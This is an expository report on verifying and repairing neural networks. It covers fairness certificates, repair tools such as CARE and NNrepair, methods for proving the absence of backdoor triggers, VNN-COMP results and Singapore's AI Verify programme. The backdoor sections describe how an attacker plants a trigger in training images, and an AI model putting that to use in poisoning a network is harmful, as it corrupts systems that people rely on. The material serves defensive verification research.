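A developer can satisfy strict individual fairness by deleting the protected attribute from the input. The insurance tree does not use age as an input, yet it accepts young applicants almost four times as often as older ones. A certificate of individual fairness therefore does not rule out discrimination through other inputs that act as substitutes for the attribute. A group-fairness result can also hide unfair decisions that cancel each other out.

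Whether a network passes also depends on the choice of groups and measure. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the comment classifier labels 3.6% of comments as toxic when they mention Black people and 1.1% when they mention people in the "other" category. The difference of 2.5 points is well within a tolerance of 10 points, although the first rate is about three times the second. The credit network failed for age in the main test but passed in a comparison with VeriFair, which merged the ages into two groups and used a tolerance of 0.15.

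Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of fairness. Verification tools usually let the user choose one. ProF can allow small differences in unprotected attributes, so two people a few years apart in age still count as similar. Justicia computes differences and ratios between groups' approval rates. It also computes equalized odds, which compares those rates separately among people who truly qualify and people who don't. These measures can disagree. When Ghosh and colleagues applied a standard bias-reduction method to a decision tree on the Census data, the racial gap in equalized odds narrowed from 0.07 to 0.05, but the ratio between the lowest and highest approval rates worsened from 0.82 to 0.60.

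## Repairing networks and ruling out backdoors

When a test or verifier shows that a network violates a property, its developer can retrain it on more data. But retraining is expensive, and it may leave the fault in place or change behaviour that was correct. Repair tools usually change only some of the weights instead. They look for a network that satisfies the property and gives different outputs from the original on as few inputs as possible. In practice, they usually measure this difference by the loss of accuracy.

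The idea of repairing neural networks comes from automated program repair. A program repair tool compares passing and failing tests to find suspicious lines of code, a step called fault localization. It then searches for a small edit that fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Choosing what to change is harder in a neural network, because it has no lines of code and a wrong decision may come from thousands of weights acting together.

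An attacker can plant a deliberate fault, called a backdoor, by stamping a small pattern (the trigger) on some of the training images and labeling all of those images as one target class. The trained network handles ordinary images normally but assigns the target class to almost any image with the trigger.

### CARE: setting neurons to fixed values

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced a tool called CARE. The researchers worked at SMU and Huawei's Singapore office. CARE has four steps:

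1. Check the property, and stop if it holds.
2. Hold one hidden neuron at a fixed value, run the network on sampled inputs, and measure how badly it misbehaves on average. Repeat this for every hidden neuron.
3. Select the 10% of neurons that contribute most to the misbehaviour.
4. Search for new weights for those neurons.

The quantity in the second step is

E[y | do(h = β)],

where h is the neuron, β is the fixed value and y measures the misbehaviour. The notation do(h = β) comes from causal statistics. It means that the experimenter sets h to β instead of waiting for inputs that happen to produce that value. For a backdoor, y is the score of the target class. For fairness, it is the difference in score between two people who differ only in a protected attribute.

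Take a small network with an ordinary input x, spread evenly over [0, 1], and a trigger pixel p, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. It has three hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(p), c = ReLU(4b − 2).

The target class scores a + c, and the other class always scores 1.2. On clean images, b and c are 0, so the target class scores at most 1 and loses. With the trigger, b is 1 and c is 2, so the target class always wins.

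The target class's average score on clean images is 0.5. Setting each neuron to 1 in turn gives:

- 1 for a
- 2.5 for b, because c rises to 2
- 1.5 for c.

Neuron b has the largest effect, so CARE would select it. Halving the weight from p to b removes the backdoor, because when the trigger is present, b then reaches only 0.5 and c stays at 0. Clean images get the same scores as before.

CARE searches for such changes by particle swarm optimization. It keeps 20 candidate sets of weights and moves each one, with some randomness, towards the best set it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. The best set is the one with the lowest value of

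(1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy),

where α sets the importance of accuracy. The search ends when the property check passes or when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, with a limit of 100 rounds.

### What "causal" means here

CARE treats the network's own computation as the causal graph, so every weight is known. Overwriting a neuron's value and running the remaining layers gives the neuron's exact effect, apart from sampling error. Causal analysis is harder in medicine, where nobody knows the full graph and hidden factors can affect both the treatment and the outcome. CARE's causal findings apply only to the network, so they can show that a neuron carries information about gender into a loan decision, but not whether gender affects applicants' incomes.

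Like the method of Sun and colleagues, a gradient comes from the network's own computation and measures the effect of an intervention, but a much smaller one. This contradicts their claim that gradients reflect only statistical correlation. In the example, raising b slightly above 0 has no effect, because c stays at 0 until b exceeds 0.5. The gradient for b is therefore zero on every clean image, even though setting b to 1 exposes the backdoor.

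CARE's measure has weaknesses of its own:

- **It depends on β.** With β = 0.5, neuron b would appear harmless.
- **It changes one neuron at a time.** If the backdoor acted through ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1), setting either b₁ or b₂ to 1 alone would do nothing on clean images.
- **It needs a baseline.** Suppose a score is the sum of an income neuron and 0.6 times a gender neuron that is 0 or 1. The gap between men and women is 0.6 if the income neuron is fixed and 0 if the gender neuron is fixed. Selecting the neuron with the highest average would blame income.

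The evidence for CARE's way of selecting neurons therefore comes from experiments. Sun and colleagues ran the same weight search on neurons chosen in other ways and on all the weights at once. The table gives averages calculated from their individual results.

| Weights adjusted | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
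| CARE's selection | 62% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Selection by gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Random selection | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| All weights | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

For fairness, even random selection removed more of the violation than CARE did, but it lowered accuracy much more. For backdoors and safety, the alternatives usually failed to find a good repair. The search over all the weights had many more weights to adjust than CARE's search, but no more time.

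### How complete CARE's repairs were

Sun and colleagues report that CARE repaired every network, but several repairs did not satisfy the stated property. The six fairness tasks required the gap between groups to be at most one percentage point, but three ended with gaps of 1.2, 2.3 and 3.7 points. Accuracy fell by up to three points.

The backdoor tests used three image classifiers, the largest a traffic-sign network with 107,595 neurons. The attack's success rate fell from over 98% to under 1%, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers assumed that the developer would not know the trigger, so they reconstructed it with an existing method and measured the success rate with the reconstruction. The results are therefore only indirect evidence that the attacker's original trigger had stopped working.

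In the safety experiments, the researchers sampled 10,000 counterexamples for each of three ACAS Xu networks. After repair, 0.65%, 0% and 0.01% of these inputs still violated the property being tested, so two of the three networks still did not satisfy their properties. The repaired networks still behaved correctly on the 10,000 sampled inputs per network that they had handled correctly before.

CARE tests its repairs but does not prove them correct. It is quick, taking two to nine minutes per repair on a dual-core computer.

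### NNrepair: solving for new weights

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) repairs a neural network by using a constraint solver to find new weights. The team came from the University of Texas, NASA Ames, Queen's University Belfast and NUS.

NNrepair can repair either the last layer or an earlier one. For an earlier layer, it first learns which neurons are usually on or off when the network correctly classifies inputs of a given class. If a misclassified input breaks this pattern, the tool treats the neurons in the wrong state as possible causes of the error. It then picks whichever of their incoming weights carry more signal on misclassified inputs than on correctly classified ones.

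The next step adapts symbolic execution. The tool runs the network on concrete inputs but adds an unknown change δ to each suspicious weight. In the paper's example, one neuron should be off for class 0, but it is on for a misclassified input. Its value on that input is

5 + 2.75 × (−1.5 + δ),

which is 0.875 when δ = 0. Turning the neuron off requires δ to be at most about −0.32. The solver returns −0.4, which changes the weight from −1.5 to −1.9 and corrects the classification. Further constraints keep the neuron off for inputs of class 0 that the network already classified correctly.

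Solving for all classes at once would be too slow, so NNrepair makes one repaired network, or "expert", per class and combines them. Its best result was on a backdoored MNIST network, where accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 10.4% to 55.9% and accuracy on clean images fell by 3.1 points. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on images with the trigger rose by only 3.8 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best way of combining the experts.

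When NNrepair repairs the last layer, the solver guarantees that each expert correctly classifies the inputs used in its repair. The guarantee does not cover other inputs, and combining the experts can break it. Usman and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on two image classifiers, CARE reduced the success of backdoor attacks by 99.9% and NNrepair by 19.3%.

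### VeRe and provable repair

*VeRe* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from Hangzhou Dianzi University, Zhejiang University, ISCAS and the University of Manchester, uses verification to choose which neurons to repair. It computes linear bounds on the network, uses them to calculate how much each neuron matters for the repair, and then optimizes the weights of the problematic neurons. This makes it less dependent on a large supply of failing inputs. On average, it cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 98.47% to 0.38%, with a performance drop of 0.9%. It also succeeded on all 36 safety repair tasks, and the repairs carried over to 99.87% of new cases.

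The name "verification-guided" can mislead, because VeRe verifies neither the repaired network nor the property over a whole region. VeRe's lead developer is also the first author of a later paper that lists it with CARE and NNrepair as methods without guarantees. That paper, by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, introduces ProRepair, which does prove its repairs:

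1. Find counterexamples to the property.
2. Work backwards from the correct output to a box of hidden-layer values that the later layers handle correctly.
3. Adjust the early layers so that the counterexamples produce values closer to this box.
4. Run a verifier on the whole input region. If the proof fails, split the region and repeat.

ProRepair repaired all 36 safety violations in its tests with a proof, while the best earlier provable method repaired eight.

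Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, keep the original weights unchanged. Their tool, PatchPro, adds a small patch network for each image around which the network needs repair, and a switch that turns the patch on for inputs within a chosen distance of that image. Training lowers DeepPoly's upper bound on how far each wrong class's score can exceed the correct one's. The repair is proved once these bounds rule out a higher score for any wrong class.

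On three MNIST networks, PatchPro repaired every listed neighbourhood, up to 1,000 at a time, without losing accuracy. CARE repaired at most 18% of them in any of the same tests. But a lookup table could give the same guarantee as PatchPro, because the switch already recognises each neighbourhood and each has one known correct label. The patches are more useful if they also protect other images, but for those the evidence comes from tests rather than a guarantee. On larger networks, PatchPro works from sampled hidden-layer values and loses its guarantee.

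| Tool | What it changes | How it finds the change | Repaired property |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Neurons with a large average effect | Particle swarm optimization | Tested |
| NNrepair | Weights into neurons in the wrong state, or into the last layer | Constraint solving | Tested |
| VeRe | Neurons ranked by linear bounds | Optimization | Tested |
| PatchPro | Nothing in the original network; adds patches | Training on DeepPoly bounds | Proved near listed images on small networks, otherwise tested |
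| ProRepair | Early layers | Repeated adjustment and verification | Proved over the stated regions |

### Proving that no trigger works

A company that buys a trained network may want evidence that it contains no backdoor. Pham and Sun developed a method for this at SMU, described in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). The user states a trigger size, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and a success rate θ, such as 90%. The method tries to show that no trigger of that size makes the network classify a fraction θ or more of images as a given target class. The trigger can have any pixel values and any position, but it must be the same on every image.

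The first part of the method is a proof about a small set of K images:

1. Choose a position for the trigger. A 3 × 3 trigger has 676 possible positions on an MNIST image.
2. For each image, let the nine trigger pixels take any value, keep the other pixels fixed, and use DeepPoly to bound the class scores. Add the condition that the target class wins.
3. Combine the constraints for all K images, using the same nine pixel values throughout. If they have no solution, no trigger at this position works on every image in the set.
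4. Repeat for the other positions.

A solution may be spurious, so the tool tests the trigger on the real network. If the trigger fails, the tool uses optimization to search for one that works.

The second part is statistical. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all of five random images with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If such a trigger existed, at most 41% of random sets of five could be safe. In general, the limit is

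1 − θᴷ.

The tool draws random sets one at a time and counts how many it can prove safe. If the share proved safe is clearly above the limit, the tool reports that no such trigger exists. DeepPoly's imprecision can only lower the count, so it cannot cause the tool to miss a trigger.

A sequential test decides when there is enough evidence. With θ = 90%, K = 5, error rates of 1% and a margin of one percentage point around the limit, 95 safe sets in a row are enough. One example network needed 95 sets for the target digit 0 but 188 for the digit 2. Lower success rates are harder to rule out. For θ = 80% and K = 10, the limit rises to 89%, and the test needs at least 206 safe sets.

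### How large the networks were

Pham and Sun ran the full statistical test on six MNIST networks, the largest with five layers of 50 neurons. With θ = 90% and K = 5, it cleared three networks for all ten target digits and a fourth for nine. The largest ReLU network took 5.7 hours per digit on average, and the largest tanh network reached its ten-hour limit.

Bigger networks, including three convolutional networks and one with three layers of 1,024 neurons, were tested only in a simpler experiment. It used one fixed set of 100 images for each of 51 networks and verified 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target digit. This rules out only triggers that work on every image in the set. A trigger with a 90% success rate would almost certainly fail on at least one of 100 images, so the result is only weak evidence against realistic backdoors.

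The tool can also find triggers. The researchers tried to plant backdoors in 45 networks, and the tool recovered the trigger in all 33 where the attack had worked. It also found two triggers with a success rate of at least 80% in a network trained only on clean data, which shows that a network can have a weakness that works like a backdoor but that nobody planted.

A finding that a network has no backdoor holds only for the stated trigger size and for images like those in the test set. A user who suspects an oddly shaped trigger can specify a square large enough to cover it, although the bounds may then be too loose to prove anything. The method generally does not cover triggers that vary from image to image, such as a realistic reflection. It also could not have confirmed CARE's backdoor repairs, because the smallest of those networks had 31,610 neurons, while the full statistical test reached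 only 250 hidden neurons.

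## Competition record and links to Western tools

Most of the results so far come from tests in which researchers themselves chose the networks, time limits and rival tools. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a more neutral comparison because its organizers run every tool on the same problems. Groups in China and Singapore have mostly stayed out of it. They led none of the 46 entries ranked between 2022 and 2026, although individual researchers helped build the winning tool and one of the benchmarks.

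### Formats, hardware and scoring

Brix and colleagues describe the first edition, in 2020, as a friendly contest without a winner. Eight teams used their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so their results were not comparable. Since 2021, the organizers have run the tools on rented Amazon servers. Teams choose a server with either many processor cores or fewer cores and a graphics processor. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report that nearly every option costs about three dollars an hour, so no team gains by paying for a bigger machine.

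The file formats also date from 2021. Networks come in ONNX, a common format for trained models, and properties come in VNN-LIB, a language for describing what would count as a counterexample. Each team supplies scripts that automatically install its tool and run it on a given problem.

A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as 100 images for one classifier, and each problem has a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the organizers raised the penalty from 100 points and dropped a bonus for speed.

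The organizers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. If the best tool earns 900 points and another earns 720, the second tool gets 80. A negative total counts as zero. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so each benchmark has the same weight however many problems it contains. In 2026, a benchmark of 12 problems counted as much as one of 1,080.

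Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the competition also split its benchmarks into two tracks. The regular track contains those that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track contains the rest.

For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed in 2021, the majority answer was treated as correct. Since 2022, a tool that reports a violation has had to supply a counterexample, which the organizers run through the network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Two tools swapped fifth and sixth place depending on whether the scoring allowed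 a small tolerance.

In 2026, the organizers gave full points for a counterexample whose output fell short of violating the property by up to 10⁻⁴, but they no longer accepted such a counterexample as proof that another tool's "holds" answer was wrong.

### Results from 2020 to 2026

The last column of the table starts in 2023 and covers only proposers whom the yearly reports name.

| Year | Tools | Winner | Ranked tools led from China or Singapore | Benchmarks with proposers from there |
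|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8, unranked | None | – | – |
| 2021 | 12 | α,β-CROWN | None in the top three | – |
| 2022 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | None | – |
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | None | None among the 10 scored |
| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | None | None |
| 2025 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | None | cersyve |
| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN | None | cersyve |

Most entrants came from the United States and Europe, but a team from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar competed in 2025 and 2026, and one from the University of New South Wales in Sydney competed in 2026.

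ARCH-COMP, the contest for neural controllers that Sasaki and colleagues describe, had no entrants from China or Singapore in 2026 either.

### Participation through people and benchmarks

The winning team in 2023 included Xiangru Zhong of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. Zhong then moved to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and co-led the winning teams of 2025 and 2026.

Tsinghua University has an older link with α,β-CROWN. Minlie Huang and Zhouxing Shi, who worked on verifying language models at Tsinghua, co-wrote the 2020 paper on auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the tool's linear bounds. Shi was at the University of California, Los Angeles, by 2022 and co-led the winning team in 2024. Some Chinese expertise has therefore reached the competition through American universities.

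The clearest direct contribution is the benchmark cersyve, which Yujie Yang and Shengbo Eben Li of Tsinghua proposed with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, where Yang also had an affiliation. It tests neural safety certificates, which resemble the barrier certificates used for neural controllers. Most benchmarks cover small regions around sample inputs, but a certificate has to meet its conditions throughout the state space. Cersyve therefore combines the physics, the safety limits and the controller into a single network that an ordinary verifier can take as input.

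The cersyve benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has two certificates, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The verifier checks that the certificate respects the safety limits and that the system can never leave the certified safe set. The networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In the 2026 competition, cersyve had 12 problems and counted as much as the benchmark with 1,080.

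CCTSDB-YOLO, a 2023 benchmark, is named after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset. In 2024, Brix and colleagues had not obtained a description of it, and the reports for 2025 and 2026 don't list a proposer. The dataset alone doesn't show that a Chinese team proposed the benchmark, because researchers at the West University of Timișoara in Romania also used Chinese images to test the networks in their own traffic-sign benchmark.

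### Possible reasons for staying out

The engineering work required may keep some teams from submitting a tool. In the competition's first three years, the organizers, Brix and colleagues, saw a large and growing gap between the number of teams that registered and the number that submitted a tool. They suspect that many teams could not spare the effort to support the formats and such varied benchmarks. The scoring also favours tools that support everything, which they concede may deter newcomers. These observations are about teams in general, not specifically those in China or Singapore.

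Competing now takes more work because the number of benchmarks has grown, from five in 2020 to 12 in 2022 and 30 in 2026. A specialized tool has no chance of a high rank. In 2023, FastBATLLNN solved all 32 problems in the one benchmark it was designed for but came last with 100 points, while α,β-CROWN won with 930.9.

Small mistakes can also ruin an entry. NeuralSAT initially scored zero in the regular track in 2024 because its correct answers were in the wrong format, and the organizers later published corrected results. In 2026, they counted 955 of Agate's answers as incorrect, which its developer blamed on a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

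But small teams have managed to enter the competition. Two people at George Mason University entered NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2023 and second in 2025. In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organizers, entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple. It runs a standard attack and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN from the auto_LiRPA library. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track and came ninth out of 13. The Shenzhen group built its tool MpBP on auto_LiRPA in 2022, so the group could probably have entered with moderate effort.

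Many of the methods would be too slow for the competition. Ladner and colleagues list a total time limit of 132.2 hours for the 2026 regular track, an average of about 141 seconds per problem. DeepSRGR averaged more than ten minutes per image in its developers' tests.

The small ACAS Xu networks, on which Chinese groups tested NARv, CLEVEREST and DeepCDCL, no longer distinguish between the best tools. The competition allows 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu problems. In 2023, the American tool nnenum solved all of them without a graphics processor, and Marabou solved 181. In the tests of DeepCDCL, however, Marabou left dozens of properties unproved. DeepCDCL's developers may have used harder problems, or the Marabou team may have configured Marabou much better than they did. The competition removes this kind of doubt because each team tunes its own verifier.

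There is good evidence that some groups do not enter the competition because it does not score the kind of results their tools produce. It awards points for showing that a property holds or is violated, but not for counting violations, as NPAQ and BDD4BNN do, or for repairing a network, as CARE does.

Until 2026, the property language was another obstacle. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of VNN-LIB could not express properties that apply the same network more than once, such as individual fairness, which compares the network's answers for two people. QEBVerif compares two different networks. Researchers could work around this by merging two copies into one network, as Kim and colleagues did for fairness. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition adopted in 2026, allows several networks in one property.

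Statistical tools can enter the competition but risk heavy penalties for wrong answers. The Indian entry, SobolBox, estimates a network's output range from samples and reports that a property holds if that range contains no violation. In 2025, it gave 55 wrong answers under the strict rule and came last. DeepPAC and PROVERO would face the same risk.

For binarized networks, size is the bigger problem. The Romanian benchmark has consisted of such networks since 2023, but the smallest has about 905,000 parameters, more than 17 times as many as the largest network in NPAQ's tests. In 2023, no tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN found 42 counterexamples.

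Input format and research interests both played a part in keeping SMU's SOCRATES platform out of the competition. Jun Sun's group released SOCRATES in 2020 as a general platform for analysing neural networks, with its own input format. The competition settled on ONNX and VNN-LIB a year later, so an entry would have needed a translator. Writing one would have been a modest amount of work, so the format alone probably did not keep SMU out. The group's later research on fairness, repair and backdoors would also have earned it few points.

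Supporting other people's benchmarks can take months and, unlike developing a new method that beats its baseline, usually doesn't lead to a conference paper. There is no direct evidence that this publication incentive influenced groups in China or Singapore, and it also applies to the American and European universities that do enter the competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the organizers began letting participants publish short papers in the host symposium's proceedings. No team from China or Singapore entered that year or the next.

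On 21 January 2026, VNN-COMP held a half-day lab at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in Singapore. The second half included demonstrations of how to propose a benchmark and enter a tool. Six months later, Singapore still had no entry, so a lack of instructions is unlikely to be the main reason for the absence.

The evidence is strongest for running time and unscored properties because they follow from published measurements and the competition rules. Engineering work is plausible, but the evidence for it is about teams in general.

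### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

The 2026 results make the engineering explanation less convincing for the future. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University entered vibecheck, a verifier they built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope optimization, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU.

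It came second in both tracks. In the regular track it scored 2,278.6 out of 2,400, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, which a large team had developed over several years. It ran on every benchmark and gave no incorrect answers. Bak's group also entered nnenum, its older verifier, which came 11th with 489.3 points.

Any group in this field could manage two months of work. Bak's vibecheck shows that an expert no longer needs a large team to implement known methods and support 30 benchmarks. A newcomer might not do as well, since Bak is one of the competition's general chairs and had been developing verifiers for years.

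The result also doesn't apply to the editions before 2026, when coding tools were weaker and the engineering took more effort. The 2027 edition will be a better test, because every group now knows what is possible. If Chinese and Singaporean groups still don't enter, the engineering work is unlikely to explain their absence.

### Borrowed components

Shared code and joint papers have connected research groups in China and Singapore to Western work much more closely than the competition has. The first eight rows of the table show tools from China and Singapore, and the last three show tools from elsewhere.

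| Tool | Developed at | Borrowed or shared component | Origin of the component | Foreign co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSymbol | ISCAS, National University of Defense Technology | Symbolic intervals from ReluVal | Columbia | Liverpool |
| DeepSRGR | ISCAS, Zhejiang, SMU | DeepPoly | ETH Zurich | None |
| ARENA | NUS | DeepPoly, constraints from PRIMA | ETH Zurich | None |
| QEBVerif | ShanghaiTech, SMU | DeepPoly | ETH Zurich | None |
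| Backdoor verifier | SMU | DeepPoly | ETH Zurich | None |
| NARv | Shenzhen, ShanghaiTech | Marabou as exact solver | Stanford, Hebrew University | None |
| DeepCDCL | ISCAS | Marabou as exact solver | Stanford, Hebrew University | Liverpool |
| MpBP | Shenzhen | auto_LiRPA | α,β-CROWN team | None |
| ACT | New South Wales | Eager falsification | East China Normal | None |
| Marabou | Stanford, Hebrew University | Proof production | Joint work | East China Normal |
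| α,β-CROWN | Illinois and others | auto_LiRPA | Joint work | Tsinghua |

DeepPoly appears in four of the first eight rows and Marabou in two. Both can be modified, so a small group can build on them to test a new idea without writing a whole verifier. However, the new tool's speed then depends on the old one's. NARv and DeepCDCL, for example, still need Marabou to solve the hard cases. Marabou last competed in 2024, when it came third.

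Western tools have adopted individual techniques from research in China and Singapore. None of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition is described by its developers as an extension of a complete verifier from either country.

ACT, the Sydney entry, is the clearest case of a borrowed technique. Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui credit eager falsification as one of several sources for their tool's search strategy. This method, from East China Normal, first checks the rival class most likely to yield a counterexample. ACT came tenth, just behind SuperSimple. This ranking is weak evidence about eager falsification because ACT combines it with at least three other search techniques and the competition scores only the whole tool.

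### Proofs for "holds" answers

East China Normal University's work on Marabou addresses a gap in the competition's rules. Tools must supply a counterexample when they report a violation but need no evidence to report "holds". The organizers can therefore catch a false "holds" answer only if another tool finds a counterexample.

In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that all 200 properties in a vision transformer benchmark held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 79. After the contest, the α,β-CROWN team found that some of Marabou's answers were unsound. Marabou had passed the problems to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

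Marabou had come second with 594.1 points, 100 of them from this benchmark. Without those 100 points, it would have come fourth, and α,β-CROWN would have gained about 60 points because its score on the benchmark depended on Marabou's total.

In 2022, Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz published a method that lets Marabou produce checkable proofs. An error in the main solver would show up as a proof that fails the check. The proofs don't cover all of Marabou's features, so they might not have helped with the vision transformers.

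The organizers have so far relied on test cases. SAT ReLU, a benchmark from the University of Manchester, contains artificial problems with known answers. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025, every problem in it had a counterexample, so any "holds" answer pointed to a bug. Such benchmarks can expose an unsound tool, but they can't confirm its answers on other networks. Ladner and colleagues cite the 2022 paper among the research on proofs. They list requiring a proof with every "holds" answer as a longer-term goal for the competition.

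## Academic verification and Singapore's AI Verify

Under AI Verify, the Singapore government's AI testing programme, a company runs tests on sample data to check claims about its AI system, and records how it manages the system. This is a looser sense of "verify" than that of verification researchers, who work on proofs. None of the documented tests gives a formal guarantee, and there is no public evidence that AI Verify has adopted a verifier from a university.

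### What AI Verify consists of

AI Verify consists of a framework, which is a long checklist for companies, and a toolkit, which is free software that runs technical tests and combines the results with the checklist in a report. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched a trial version in May 2022 after consulting companies such as Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. The code became open source in June 2023, when IMDA also set up the AI Verify Foundation as a non-profit subsidiary to run the programme. The foundation's premier members are IMDA and eight companies.

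The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, revised in 2025, covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. For each principle, it lists desired outcomes, the steps that lead to them and the evidence a company should keep. Most of these steps are process checks, which a company answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and supports with documents. For example, one robustness check is whether the company has adopted training methods that reduce the risk from known adversarial attacks, or has decided not to.

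The user's choice of report contents determines which tests the toolkit runs, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*. Companies that want a standard selection can use a report template. For tabular data and images, the technical tests in the standard templates cover only fairness, explainability and robustness.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the finished report does not pass or fail the system. The foundation's 71-page *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) describes a mock credit-risk model. At least 24 of its 85 process checks fall under each of the three possible answers. A company can therefore complete a report that openly lists 24 or more steps it has not taken.

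### What the technical tests measure

The user uploads the model as a saved file, along with a test dataset, the correct answers and a few settings, such as which feature is sensitive. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, using its outputs but not its weights. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists the tests.

| Principle | What the tests compute |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Differences between groups on eight measures, such as the false negative rate |
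| Explainability | How much each feature contributes to the model's predictions |
| Robustness | Accuracy on the original data and on altered data |

The fairness tests compare how often the model makes mistakes for each group. If a lender's model wrongly rejects 20% of creditworthy men and 30% of creditworthy women, the gap in false negative rates is ten percentage points. This result applies only to the people in the dataset.

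The framework covers individual fairness only through a process check, for which a company documents a "counterfactual fairness assessment". A certificate from a tool such as FairQuant could serve as evidence, although the framework doesn't mention this.

The main robustness test uses a boundary attack, a method that researchers at the University of Tübingen developed. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox*, it has two stages:

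1. Add enough random black and white specks to an input to make the model misclassify it.
2. Reduce the noise step by step while the model still gets the input wrong.

The toolkit then reports the model's accuracy on the original and the altered data, the number of altered inputs, and the number of inputs for which the attack failed.

These accuracy figures omit the most useful result, which is how much noise remained at the end of the attack. Suppose that changing an input by 0.01 fools one model, while another withstands any change below 0.4. The attack stops only at inputs the model gets wrong, so both models misclassify the altered input. If the software works as documented, a fragile model and a robust one could therefore have nearly the same accuracy figures. The AI Verify Foundation warns that the test was designed for images and that results for tabular data need caution, but its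 tutorial for the standard classification report runs the test on tabular data.

A second test, the AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox*, works only on images and avoids the problem by fixing the size of the change in advance. It applies noise, blur, digital changes such as compression, or simulated rain, fog and snow, each at five levels of severity, and measures accuracy at each level.

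Neither test proves anything about untested inputs, even when a proof would be easy. The mock model in the sample report is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. If every feature changes by at most ε, the total changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose an applicant's total is 0.6 above the threshold and the absolute weights sum to 3. Then no change smaller than 0.2 per feature can reverse the decision. This calculation takes a fraction of a second and covers every change below that size.

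### What a passed test and a proof each show

Suppose a buyer is considering a traffic-sign classifier that correctly labels all 1,000 test images. A tester runs an adversarial attack that may change each pixel by up to 2/255, and the attack fails on every image. The buyer then runs a verifier on the same images with the same limit. The verifier proves robustness for 600 images, finds counterexamples for 10, and runs out of time on the other 390.

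| Result | What the buyer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails on 1,000 images | This attack, with these settings, found no adversarial example near these images | Whether one exists |
| The verifier proves 600 robust | No change within the limit alters the class of these 600 images | The effect of larger or different changes |
| The verifier finds 10 counterexamples | The network is not robust at these 10 images | How easily an attacker could find the same changes |
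| The verifier runs out of time on 390 | Nothing about these images | Whether they are robust |

The 10 counterexamples don't contradict the attack's result, because an attack can miss adversarial examples.

If the 1,000 images are a random sample of those the classifier will process in use, the buyer can conclude with 95% confidence that the same attack would fail on more than 99.7% of such images. The verifier's results support a lower figure for robust images, at least about 57%, but that figure holds against every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented.

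A regulator could use one counterexample to reject a vendor's claim that the network is robust at every test image. The 600 proofs would support a claim about those images, provided that the verifier is sound and the vendor deploys exactly the network that was verified. One of the process checks helps with the second condition, because it recommends verifying a model's digital signature and hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) before deployment and periodically afterwards. Neither the attack nor the proofs would show that the classifier works in fog.

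### The case for testing and the case for proof

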